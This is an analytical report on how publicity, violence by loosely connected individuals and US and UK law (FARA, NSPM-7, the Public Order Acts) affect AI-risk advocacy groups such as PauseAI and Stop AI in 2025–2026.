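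A ten-minute check reveals little about anyone, yet checking even 20,000 of the people who signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026 this way would take more than 3,300 hours. The group's 20 or so steady volunteers, each giving three hours a month, would need about four and a half years.

A group with more supporters is also more likely to have one who turns violent. Suppose that one supporter in 100,000 commits a serious act of violence for the cause each year (an invented rate, since nobody knows the real one). A group with 100 supporters would see a case about once in a thousand years, while a group with 30,000 would have about a one in four chance of seeing one each year. Some of these people would have turned violent without ever finding a group, but publicity still makes them more likely to have left some trace with one for a reporter to find.

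### The OpenAI lockdown of November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. WIRED reported that just before 11 am, police had received an emergency call about a man making threats near the company's Mission Bay offices. On a police radio recording, an officer or dispatcher named the man and said he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI sent its staff three pictures of him and said he was from Stop AI. It told them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Later, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

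The man was Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders. Hours before the lockdown, he had posted that he was no longer part of the group. Stop AI then published its own account. It said Kirchner had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's funds. He had also renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI kept him away from the money, expelled him, and warned the police and the companies' security teams. Members met him after the assault, and he agreed to admit publicly what he had done. They were in touch with him until Thursday evening, but on Friday morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty.

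*Pause AI and Stop AI*, an article in *Fortune* (Goldman, 2026), reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. By then, Stop AI was saying that it had removed both him and its other founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025.

PauseAI US also condemned the threat in a statement, and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. It disclosed that in February 2024 it had worked with Kirchner, who was then organising under the name No AGI, on a protest outside OpenAI. Disclosing this was sensible, because Transformer mentioned the joint protest in its guide to the groups a few days later, and readers who learned about it there first might have doubted the rest of the statement.

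### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The fullest official account is *Criminal Complaint*, which FBI agent Villalobos (2026) wrote to justify an arrest warrant. Villalobos alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 am and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 am he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. One part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction".

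Moreno-Gama, who is 20 and from Texas, faces two federal charges, one of which carries a sentence of five to 20 years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty to those on 5 May. A judge refused to release him before trial. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that his lawyers said at that hearing that he had been getting treatment for psychosis and other problems and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. In July his lawyer said he had been acutely psychotic at the time of the alleged attack, and the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*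 (2026).

Villalobos names no advocacy group in the complaint. In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and they thought she might have helped him. Maxwell (2026) reported the search in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* without connecting her to any organisation.

Public information about his contact with AI risk groups comes from the groups and from reporters. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years. Moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. He also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him yes, and he stopped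 posting several months before the attack. Elsewhere online, he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI, according to a CNN report carried by the Colorado station KRDO. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive.

Moreno-Gama had little to do with either organisation, but if he wrote the document, he shared their fear of extinction. PauseAI can show that he held no position in it, but not that he got his beliefs from somewhere else.

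Reports of a second attack followed almost at once. On 12 April, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) cited the police for its headline. Police had arrested two people over shots in the neighbourhood, on a charge of negligent discharge of a gun. OpenAI told Fox News the next day that the shots had nothing to do with Altman. Anyone who saw only the ABC report would have counted two attacks on him in three days.

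Other threats that spring came from people with various grievances. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and police did not arrest him. That month another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to mutilate employees' children as punishment for a theft he blamed on the company. His complaint doesn't sound like one about extinction, but a busy reader of a story about a backlash against AI could easily group him with PauseAI.

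### Who took the blame

After the firebombing, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Similar accusations had followed the lockdown. *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a commentary on the technology blog Techdirt, treated Kirchner as a product of the wider culture of "doomers", a hostile name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

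Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, made the case most fully to Goldman. She accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI as one source of that talk. Stop AI had publicly criticised Yudkowsky, so the blame had spread to people who had no working relationship with either suspect's group.

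Her argument is plausible up to a point. Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone has a motive for violence that someone worried about biased hiring software lacks. But the executives, including Altman, and their employees have given the same warning, so if such warnings radicalise people, protest groups are only one source. The industry's optimism may contribute too. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported the view that presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

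PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely. Without them, it says, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the group's work gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gave this argument some historical support. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. He also thought it wrong to blame violent acts on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause.

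If the charges are true, Moreno-Gama found two groups that offered lawful or at least nonviolent ways to act and still chose violence. But the firebombing doesn't settle the argument, because nobody can count the people who might have turned to violence but went on a march instead.

Being blamed has practical consequences. The US attorney in San Francisco said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy. Such an investigation can extend to a suspect's contacts, though the complaint shows no sign that this one has reached any group. Companies may also start watching activists themselves. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) says Anthropic was doing this. Sizemore said some Stop AI members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

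A low profile would have protected a group from some of this. An organisation that only briefs officials has no public forum for a stranger to join, and *Fortune* would have had little reason to profile it. But media exposure and open membership are separate choices. MIRI gives many interviews but has no local chapters, so it runs less risk of finding a suspect among its volunteers, although critics can still blame its message. Even groups with no link to a suspect may feel they have to respond. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, condemned the firebombing the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

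### Whether a radical flank helps or harms the moderates

Research on radical flanks seems at first to be contradictory. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people learned about protests that were more or less extreme. Extreme protests were those that were harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as vandalism or blocking a highway. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In every experiment people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five of the six they also supported its central cause less. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and so identified less with the protesters. Their earlier views on the issue made little difference.

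In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. Support for the moderate group increased when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but participants saw it as less radical by comparison.

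A study of a real campaign found a similar result. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news that week could explain part of the rise.

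The results are compatible because the participants were judging different groups. Feinberg and his colleagues asked about the movement that used the extreme tactics, while the later studies asked about a more moderate organisation. Somebody can dislike Just Stop Oil and think better of Friends of the Earth by contrast.

This contrast works only if people can tell the organisations apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades. PauseAI and Stop AI were founded a year apart, have similar names and share part of their history, and *Fortune* introduced them to its readers together. People who confuse them will probably think less of both, as participants did in the 2020 experiments. Cathy Rogers, one of the researchers on the Just Stop Oil study, told Transformer that a radical flank can benefit everyone by raising a topic's profile, but that violence in particular can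 leave a whole movement "tarnished".

None of these studies tested AI advocacy, or any advocacy under threat of prosecution. Participants gave opinions about groups but didn't have to decide whether joining one might draw investigators' attention. The studies also didn't measure how donors, legislators or prosecutors reacted. A rise of three percentage points in public support would not make up for a small group's loss of its main funder. People may also judge the firebombing, an alleged attempt to kill a particular man at home, very differently from a blocked motorway.

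### Insulate Britain and Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

Insulate Britain began blocking major roads in September 2021 to demand that the government insulate people's homes. The public disliked the blockades, courts jailed several members, and the group later said it had not achieved its goals. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. According to Transformer, more moderate groups were then able to win policy changes. Energy prices in Britain were also rising steeply at the time, which would have made insulation a bigger issue even without the protests.

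Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in Britain in 1999 as a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested products on animals. SHAC pressured the company's staff, banks, insurers and customers, often at people's homes. Some sympathizers damaged property and sent threats, and in 2001 attackers beat the company's managing director outside his house. So many businesses abandoned Huntingdon that the Bank of England had to provide it with banking services, but the company survived.

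SHAC's American branch published the names and home addresses of people connected with Huntingdon, along with approving reports of illegal attacks. In March 2006 a federal jury in New Jersey convicted the organisation and six activists, mainly under a 1992 law protecting businesses that use animals. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that the six had carried out the attacks themselves.

Later that year Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, whose supporters cited SHAC as a reason for it. The Act extended the earlier law to people and businesses connected with a company that uses animals, and covered threats that put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. It exempts peaceful picketing and other protected speech. But it applies to every animal rights campaigner, including those who had condemned SHAC, and it put the word "terrorism" in the title of a law about their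 cause.

Insulate Britain also left other protesters with tougher laws. After ministers complained about several climate groups, the Public Order Act 2023 created new offences, including interfering with major roads. The difference from SHAC is that moderate insulation campaigners could offer the government something it could accept. Insulate Britain inconvenienced drivers to demand a popular and fairly ordinary policy, while SHAC made people afraid in their own homes to destroy a business.

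Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's doors resembles Insulate Britain's tactics. The attack on Altman's home and the list of executives' addresses are closer to the worst acts around SHAC, though SHAC was an organised campaign and nobody has charged an accomplice in Moreno-Gama's case. If Congress passed a similar law to protect AI companies, it would apply to PauseAI too.

### What rules and disavowals can do

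PauseAI US volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities before protests and turn away signs with any image that might suggest violence, such as blood. One volunteer's job is to keep protesters from obstructing the pavement. These rules give the group a good deal of control over its own events. They also help it show that it opposes violence, because an agreement that volunteers signed before an attack is more convincing than a statement written afterwards.

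The rules do much less about people who never volunteer. Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had gone no further in joining PauseAI, and that the Discord server belonged to the global network, not PauseAI US. Few newspaper readers will remember that distinction, although it is a real one within PauseAI.

Banning illegal acts also pushes activists into other groups. "I kicked them out," Elmore said of Kirchner and Reichstadter, who went on to found Stop AI. PauseAI was better off without them. Their removal may not have helped the cause as a whole, because the two activists most willing to break the law no longer had to answer to a law-abiding organisation, though they might have ignored its rules anyway.

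Stop AI's ban on violent talk kept the subject off its forum, but Moreno-Gama stopped posting and the group lost track of him. A moderator who gets a question like his can't easily tell a bad joke from a warning sign. Reporting every such question to the police would mean reporting many harmless people, and others might stop speaking freely.

Stop AI handled Kirchner better because its members knew him. They noticed that he had changed, controlled the money he wanted, and warned the police and the companies before anyone outside the group was hurt. Small groups have this advantage over large ones, and a group that grows quickly through publicity is likely to lose it.

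Groups can at least check the few people who speak for them. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, hired the podcast host John Sherman as director of public engagement. Transformer reported that it soon parted with him, after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. The centre might have avoided the embarrassment by searching his old recordings before appointing him. But it could not stop him from working in the field, and that November he launched his own organisation to warn the public about extinction.

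A group that quickly disavows an attack gets its side into the story. Goldman reported in her opening paragraph that PauseAI and Stop AI had condemned the attack and denied that the suspect was ever a member. The headline still called them "the anti-AI groups facing questions" after the attack. Nobody seems to have measured whether such statements make readers blame the groups less.

The wording of a group's statement can also do damage. Stop AI ended its statement about Kirchner with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might attack them. PauseAI nearly made a worse mistake in April. When it banned Moreno-Gama, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group did with any banned user, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them. If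 the moderator had deleted them all, PauseAI would have looked as if it were destroying evidence. PauseAI disclosed the incident itself.

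## How governments notice a group and what they can do to it

A government can't act against a group until an official has heard of it and decided it is a problem. The official then has to find a suitable tool, and using it has to harm the group in some way. The process can stop at any of these steps. A police officer may watch a march and decide it is harmless, or a prosecutor may detest a campaign but find that nobody in it has broken a law.

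### From notice to cost

Officials have many ways of learning about a group besides the news. Police read social media, think tanks send reports to lawmakers, and companies complain. Officials also hear from the groups themselves, when they brief a minister's staff or plan a march. In England and Wales, the organiser of a march must normally give the police the date, time and route, with a name and address, at least six days ahead, so the police would know about a PauseAI UK march even if no reporter came.

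Authorities can also notice people who never wanted publicity. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) described a police bulletin showing that officers scan social media for posts against AI data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not independently verify the bulletin, but reported that it apparently dated from 4 December 2025 and spent about three of its 13 pages on threats to data centres. It reportedly went out over a national law enforcement network, so police in other states could have noticed a resident who complained online to a few dozen neighbours about a substation.

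Once officials notice a group, they decide what kind of problem it is. If they see it as a nuisance, the matter usually stays with local police. If they see it as a possible source of violence, it may go to the FBI's terrorism investigators. If they see it as an instrument of a foreign government, it may go to the Justice Department's National Security Division. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, which are offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Its article *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* (2026) describes the new category of threat in these reports as "worryingly broad".

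Mills (2026), in *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning*, adds that the reports included warnings that large AI protests could "devolve into civil unrest". Terrorism investigators have good reason to study Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom prosecutors accuse of firebombing Sam Altman's home. But if one category covers both an alleged firebomber and a large crowd, an officer can put a PauseAI march in it without believing that anyone there has broken the law.

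In *Tanks, Tear Gas, and Taxes* (2003), the sociologist Jennifer Earl classified the available tools by who uses them, distinguishing national agencies close to political leaders, such as the FBI, from local police and from private bodies. She also separated coercion, which punishes people or physically stops them, from channelling, which steers them towards tamer activity by changing what is legal or affordable. Either can be done openly or in secret.

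Tax law is a typical means of channelling. An American charity keeps its tax exemption only if it stays out of election campaigns and doesn't make lobbying a substantial part of its work. A group that accepts the exemption gives up some political activity in return for donations that cost its supporters less. The rule applies to every charity and nobody goes to jail under it, but officials can use it against groups whose opinions they dislike by reviewing only those groups.

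An inquiry can cost a group money long before a court decides anything. If answering a demand for documents took a lawyer 100 hours at $800 an hour, the $80,000 bill would consume more than half of a yearly budget like PauseAI UK's, but only about 1% of what MIRI spent in 2025. An inquiry that would only inconvenience MIRI could close a local chapter, even if it ended without a charge.

### Whether visibility, disruption or weakness draws a response

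Research on repression suggests that governments respond mainly to threat. The political scientist Christian Davenport reviewed the field in *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) and found that authorities generally respond to challenges to the existing order with some form of repression, a pattern so regular that scholars call it the law of coercive responsiveness. Democracies usually repress less, and less violently. But most of this research compares whole countries during strikes, riots or rebellions, so it offers only loose guidance on how a democracy will treat a rally of two dozen people.

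In this account, officials respond to the threat they perceive, so a minister who confuses PauseAI with opponents of data centres will respond to the wrong one.

*Protest Under Fire?* (2003), by Earl, Sarah Soule and John McCarthy, is a standard study of how police respond to single protests. The researchers used *New York Times* reports of protests in New York State between 1968 and 1973 to record whether police turned up and what they did. Police stayed away from most of the protests, even in those turbulent years. They were more likely to come when the crowd was large or the tactics were confrontational. The researchers also tested the idea that police pick on weak groups because these lack allies who could make the police regret it, and found less support for that explanation.

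Their study can't show whether publicity attracts the police, because every protest in it had made the newspaper. Large protests attract both reporters and officers, so coverage and policing would be correlated even if neither caused the other. But in Andrews and Caren's North Carolina research, demonstrations were associated with extra coverage and confrontation was not, so a peaceful group may be able to gain publicity without attracting much police attention.

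Disruption looks like the best predictor of how police respond on the day. A group's weakness probably matters more at the end of the sequence, when a small group faces the same legal costs as a large one. The response of national politicians is harder to predict from these studies, since they seldom deal with local disruption such as a blocked pavement in San Francisco. In 2026, American politicians reacted to a cause that seemed to be winning.

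### Letters about China in the summer of 2026

Residents across the United States were fighting data centres, and some Republicans in Congress suspected China of encouraging them. On 4 June, Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led a letter urging the administration to investigate. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the committee's Republicans claimed "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China had caused at least part of the opposition. The letter was addressed to Kash Patel, the FBI director, and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who lead President Trump's council of science advisers (Gizmodo, *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*). The members wanted a briefing by 18 June.

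Six days later Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general. Cotton accepted that Americans had valid concerns about energy prices and natural resources, but he complained about money, and above all about Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds a network of left-wing American nonprofits. He wrote that investigations had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". He noted that nobody had charged any part of the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), the law on undisclosed work for foreign interests, and asked for a full investigation.

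Cotton's letter is mostly about data centres, but he also cited a panel on "the existential threat of AI" as further evidence of foreign influence. Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted the panel a month earlier. Cotton wrote that two of its four speakers were affiliates of the Chinese government, one of them a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

This is awkward for any group that wants a worldwide agreement on AI, which would need China. Campaigners can hardly make the case for one without talking to Chinese scientists, most of whom work at state universities. This contact makes an agreement look feasible to Sanders, but it looks like infiltration to Cotton. If Cotton later heard about a private meeting, it might look no better to him than a public panel.

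The Office of Representative Gooden (2026) released a third letter, which six House Republicans sent to Blanche on 21 July. They asked him to find out whether groups campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents, and whether nonprofit structures were hiding foreign influence. They also cited news reports that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding and that a House committee was seeking a review of tax exemptions for nonprofits it considered aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

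The officials have a reasonable case. According to the six members, Chinese and Russian state media have criticised American data centres while both governments invest heavily in AI at home. The members also cited a June report in which OpenAI described influence operations linked to China and aimed at American debates about AI. Voters may judge an argument differently if they know that a rival government paid for it, and asking for disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

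The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the politicians made, because a foreign government can try to stir up opposition without causing much of it. Cotton and the six House members relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners also run warehouses of computers and want cheap power and easy permits. OpenAI, too, gains if people doubt its critics' motives. Cotton said charities with foreign funding had passed more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, but that figure covers far more than AI.

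Mills cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed building an AI data centre in their area. People have ordinary reasons to oppose a very large building near their homes, and officials have not published evidence that Chinese messages changed many minds.

### Trump's posts and the Justice Department's notice

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay called for a slower pace, President Trump extended the accusation to people who warn about AI itself. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote in a series of posts on Truth Social, adding that only China was happy about it. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and climate change, which he also calls hoaxes. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong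 and smart president.

Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, quotes another post in which Trump called people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". The post grouped organisations such as PauseAI with residents' associations, though the two may dislike each other's arguments.

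The timing suggests that Trump was reacting to the scientists and chief executives who had dominated the news that week. Small groups had done little to provoke him, but his attack on their cause applied even to a group that had refused every interview since 2023. A low profile can keep officials from learning a group's name, but a president can still condemn its beliefs. Basu also reported that Sacks had blamed AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". People who think this way may take an interest in donors as well as the groups that appear on television.

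The Justice Department published its notice on foreign agents on 16 September, according to an alert that the law firm Wiley issued the same day, *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). Mills, writing on 25 September, dated the notice to "this week", which is several days too late. Klippenstein gives both 10 and 19 September for another post, in which Trump promised to look for "BAD" using the existing criminal and civil justice system. The post's serial number is higher than those of the 14 September posts, so 19 September must be right, and the post can't have prompted the notice.

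In the notice, the department reminded citizens and foreigners that they could be prosecuted for failing to disclose work as a foreign agent. It described foreign governments using covert funding and false affiliations to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings". Klippenstein noted that the department mentioned public demonstrations but identified no particular protests. He inferred that the target was AI's critics because Trump had attacked them two days earlier.

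That inference is plausible but unproven. Wiley's lawyers didn't mention AI when they explained the notice to their clients, and thought it might signal more enforcement after a quiet year. The quiet was deliberate, since Pam Bondi, then attorney general, had told prosecutors in February 2025 to reserve criminal charges under these laws for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The notice was also odd because it was a public reminder with no new case attached. Aaron and Hickey (2026) devoted a podcast episode to it, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, which Just Security introduced as a discussion of an "unusual announcement".

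### What the foreign agents law requires

Congress passed FARA in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda before the Second World War. The law's purpose is disclosure. Congress hoped a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists, according to *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, on the website of the law firm Caplin & Drysdale.

A person has to register if they act as an agent of a foreign principal, do work that the law covers, and don't qualify for an exemption. A foreign principal can be a government or political party, but also a company, foundation or private individual. Acting as an agent includes acting at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. The law covers work such as trying to influence the public or officials on American policy. Exemptions cover some academic and humanitarian work, for example, and some lobbyists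 for private foreign clients who register under a separate law.

A foreign agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days, report every six months, label anything published for the foreign principal and file copies with the department within 48 hours, according to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century*. A wilful violation carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the department's *FARA Index and Act*.

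The department's notice also covered section 951 of the federal criminal code, which applies only to agents of foreign governments or foreign officials. These agents must notify the attorney general before they act, and registering under FARA counts as notifying the attorney general. Violations carry up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors mostly use section 951 for conduct that resembles spying.

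Merely agreeing with China doesn't make anyone a foreign agent under either law. Klippenstein and Mills blur this point. Klippenstein wrote that anyone who furthers a foreign power's "goals" in public must notify the government. But in the passage that Wiley quotes, the department said the duty arises "when a person acts in the United States as an agent". A PauseAI volunteer who calls for a pause that Beijing might also welcome has no duty to register unless the volunteer acts as a foreign principal's agent.

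FARA is still broad enough to worry groups with partners abroad. ICNL (2025), an organisation that works on nonprofit law, objected that it treats a paid lobbyist for the Chinese government much like a volunteer who hands out a little money from Canadians for hurricane relief in Florida. Much of the trouble comes from the word "request". Read literally, the law could make an American group the agent of a European sister organisation that asks it to hold a rally on a certain day. A federal appeals court narrowed that reading in a 1982 case about an Irish republican charity, placing a "request" somewhere between a command and a plea. A general appeal to join a global day of protest would probably not count as a request under that ruling, but an instruction from a foreign office that also funds the group might.

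PauseAI, with chapters in several countries, has to think about such cases even if nobody ever investigates it. A careful group can record who makes its decisions and who pays for its work, and ask a lawyer whether it should register. Registration is lawful and fairly cheap, but the label "foreign agent" would help the group's opponents. The Justice Department may soon revise its rules. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) predicts wider exemptions of the kind that corporations and law firms commonly use, which would help a small campaign group less.

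Civil-liberties lawyers also fear selective enforcement. A vague law lets officials choose whom to target, and people who can't tell what it prohibits may avoid lawful activity too. Officials can defend the law by saying that it applies to every political viewpoint and that prosecutors must prove a wilful violation to convict anyone of a crime.

FBI agents raided homes and offices of an activist group, the African People's Socialist Party, before dawn, and prosecutors accused its leaders of working for Russia. In 2024 a jury acquitted the defendants of acting as unregistered Russian agents but convicted four activists of conspiring to do so. Each faced up to five years in prison but got three years' probation and 300 hours of community service. Manins (2026), in *Political activists seek landmark free-speech ruling in novel case*, reported that appeal judges in Atlanta questioned the prosecution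 at a hearing that summer. But the court upheld the convictions on 5 August, according to The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026).

The charges in this case came under section 951, although The Militant, a socialist weekly that opposes FARA, calls it a FARA case. Prosecutors said that a Russian who worked with his country's intelligence service had directed and paid for some of the activists' work, which goes well beyond shared opinions. Nobody has alleged anything similar about PauseAI, MIRI or ControlAI. The ruling still matters to them because it upholds a conspiracy conviction even though the jury did not find that the defendants had become agents. The Biden administration brought the case, so the risk doesn't come from only one party.

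### What NSPM-7 directs

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025. It orders the FBI's joint terrorism task forces, which combine federal agents with local police, to investigate and disrupt people and organisations that engage in political violence or intimidation. The task forces must also investigate those who recruit, fund or assist them. The memorandum orders the Treasury to trace the money and the tax authority to make sure that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence, even indirectly. It also directs investigators to look into FARA violations by groups with foreign ties that support domestic terrorism.

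In the presidential memorandum NSPM-7, Trump listed anti-American, anti-Christian and anti-capitalist beliefs as common threads in violent conduct. WIRED describes the memorandum as an instruction to target anyone who holds such beliefs, which is a little broader than the text. A presidential memorandum can't make a belief a crime, but investigators could use the list to decide whom to look into before anyone has done anything. Criticism of technology isn't on the list, though an official could easily see a march against some of the world's richest companies as anti-capitalist.

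An AI risk group is most likely to be investigated under NSPM-7 because of someone else's violence. If prosecutors treated the firebombing of Altman's home as domestic terrorism, the memorandum would also lead investigators to ask who had recruited or radicalised Moreno-Gama. His messages on PauseAI's Discord server would be an obvious source. Even if they didn't implicate PauseAI, the group would have to spend time and money explaining them.

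### October to December

The language in Washington grew harsher in the autumn. In October, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* that Trump had used those words about people who resist AI. "Holdouts" could mean campaigners, or just people who don't want to use the technology, so a group can't infer much from the phrase about whether it is at risk. Opposition to treating AI's critics as enemies extends beyond the left. The article appeared in The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, which is well to Trump's right on many questions, and the objection in its summary was that technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights.

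By November, AI industry groups had spent months seeking a new "critical infrastructure" designation and more freedom for companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about citizens, according to Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*. The industry has an ordinary security argument for this after a firebombing and several threats. But if it succeeds, a company guard's note about a regular protester could more easily reach the FBI, and the protester's group would have no way to correct it.

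### Who has actually faced investigation

No AI risk group appears as the target of a federal foreign-influence investigation in the letters, Trump's posts or the Justice Department's notice. As of early December 2026, none was publicly known to face charges under FARA or section 951. Local prosecutors have charged people from Stop AI, but over blocking OpenAI's doors rather than foreign ties.

The Singham network is in a different position. Citing one unnamed source, Crozier (2026) reported on 29 June, in *China-based megadonor funding leftist activism now under DOJ investigation*, that a grand jury was investigating Singham. A grand jury can demand documents and testimony without charging anyone. According to Klippenstein, a homeland security official also told him in 2025 that Singham was under scrutiny in connection with NSPM-7. Opponents of data centres fall in between. Police have read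 their posts, and members of Congress have asked for investigations into who funds them.

These facts are better evidence about charges than about surveillance. Prosecutors eventually have to make charges public, but grand juries meet in secret and the FBI can look into a group without ever telling it, so an AI risk group could be under investigation now without knowing it. Still, the known pattern suggests that officials were more interested in foreign money and apparent success in blocking construction than in television appearances. PauseAI US has held public protests for years, and Cotton, who was looking for targets, didn't mention it.

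### Protest law in Britain

British protest law is mostly about disruption. Under the Public Order Act 1986, police can set conditions on a march, such as its route, if they reasonably expect serious disorder, damage, disruption or intimidation. Since 2022 they have also been able to set conditions when noise may seriously disrupt a nearby organisation, which could apply to a loud protest outside Google DeepMind's London office. A protester who knowingly breaks a condition commits an offence.

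The Public Order Act 2023 added offences such as locking oneself to an object and interfering with key infrastructure. The original list covers roads, railways, energy and newspaper printing, but not data centres. Ministers can add to it by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. Adding data centres would affect their opponents sooner than it would affect PauseAI.

Penalties rise steeply when protesters set out to cause disruption. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison for helping to plan the disruption of the M25 motorway in November 2022. Four others got four years each. Much of the evidence came from an online call to recruit volunteers, which a newspaper reporter had joined and recorded. The Court of Appeal later reduced all five sentences, Hallam's to four years. The campaign may have gained supporters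 for Friends of the Earth, a different group from the one whose members went to prison.

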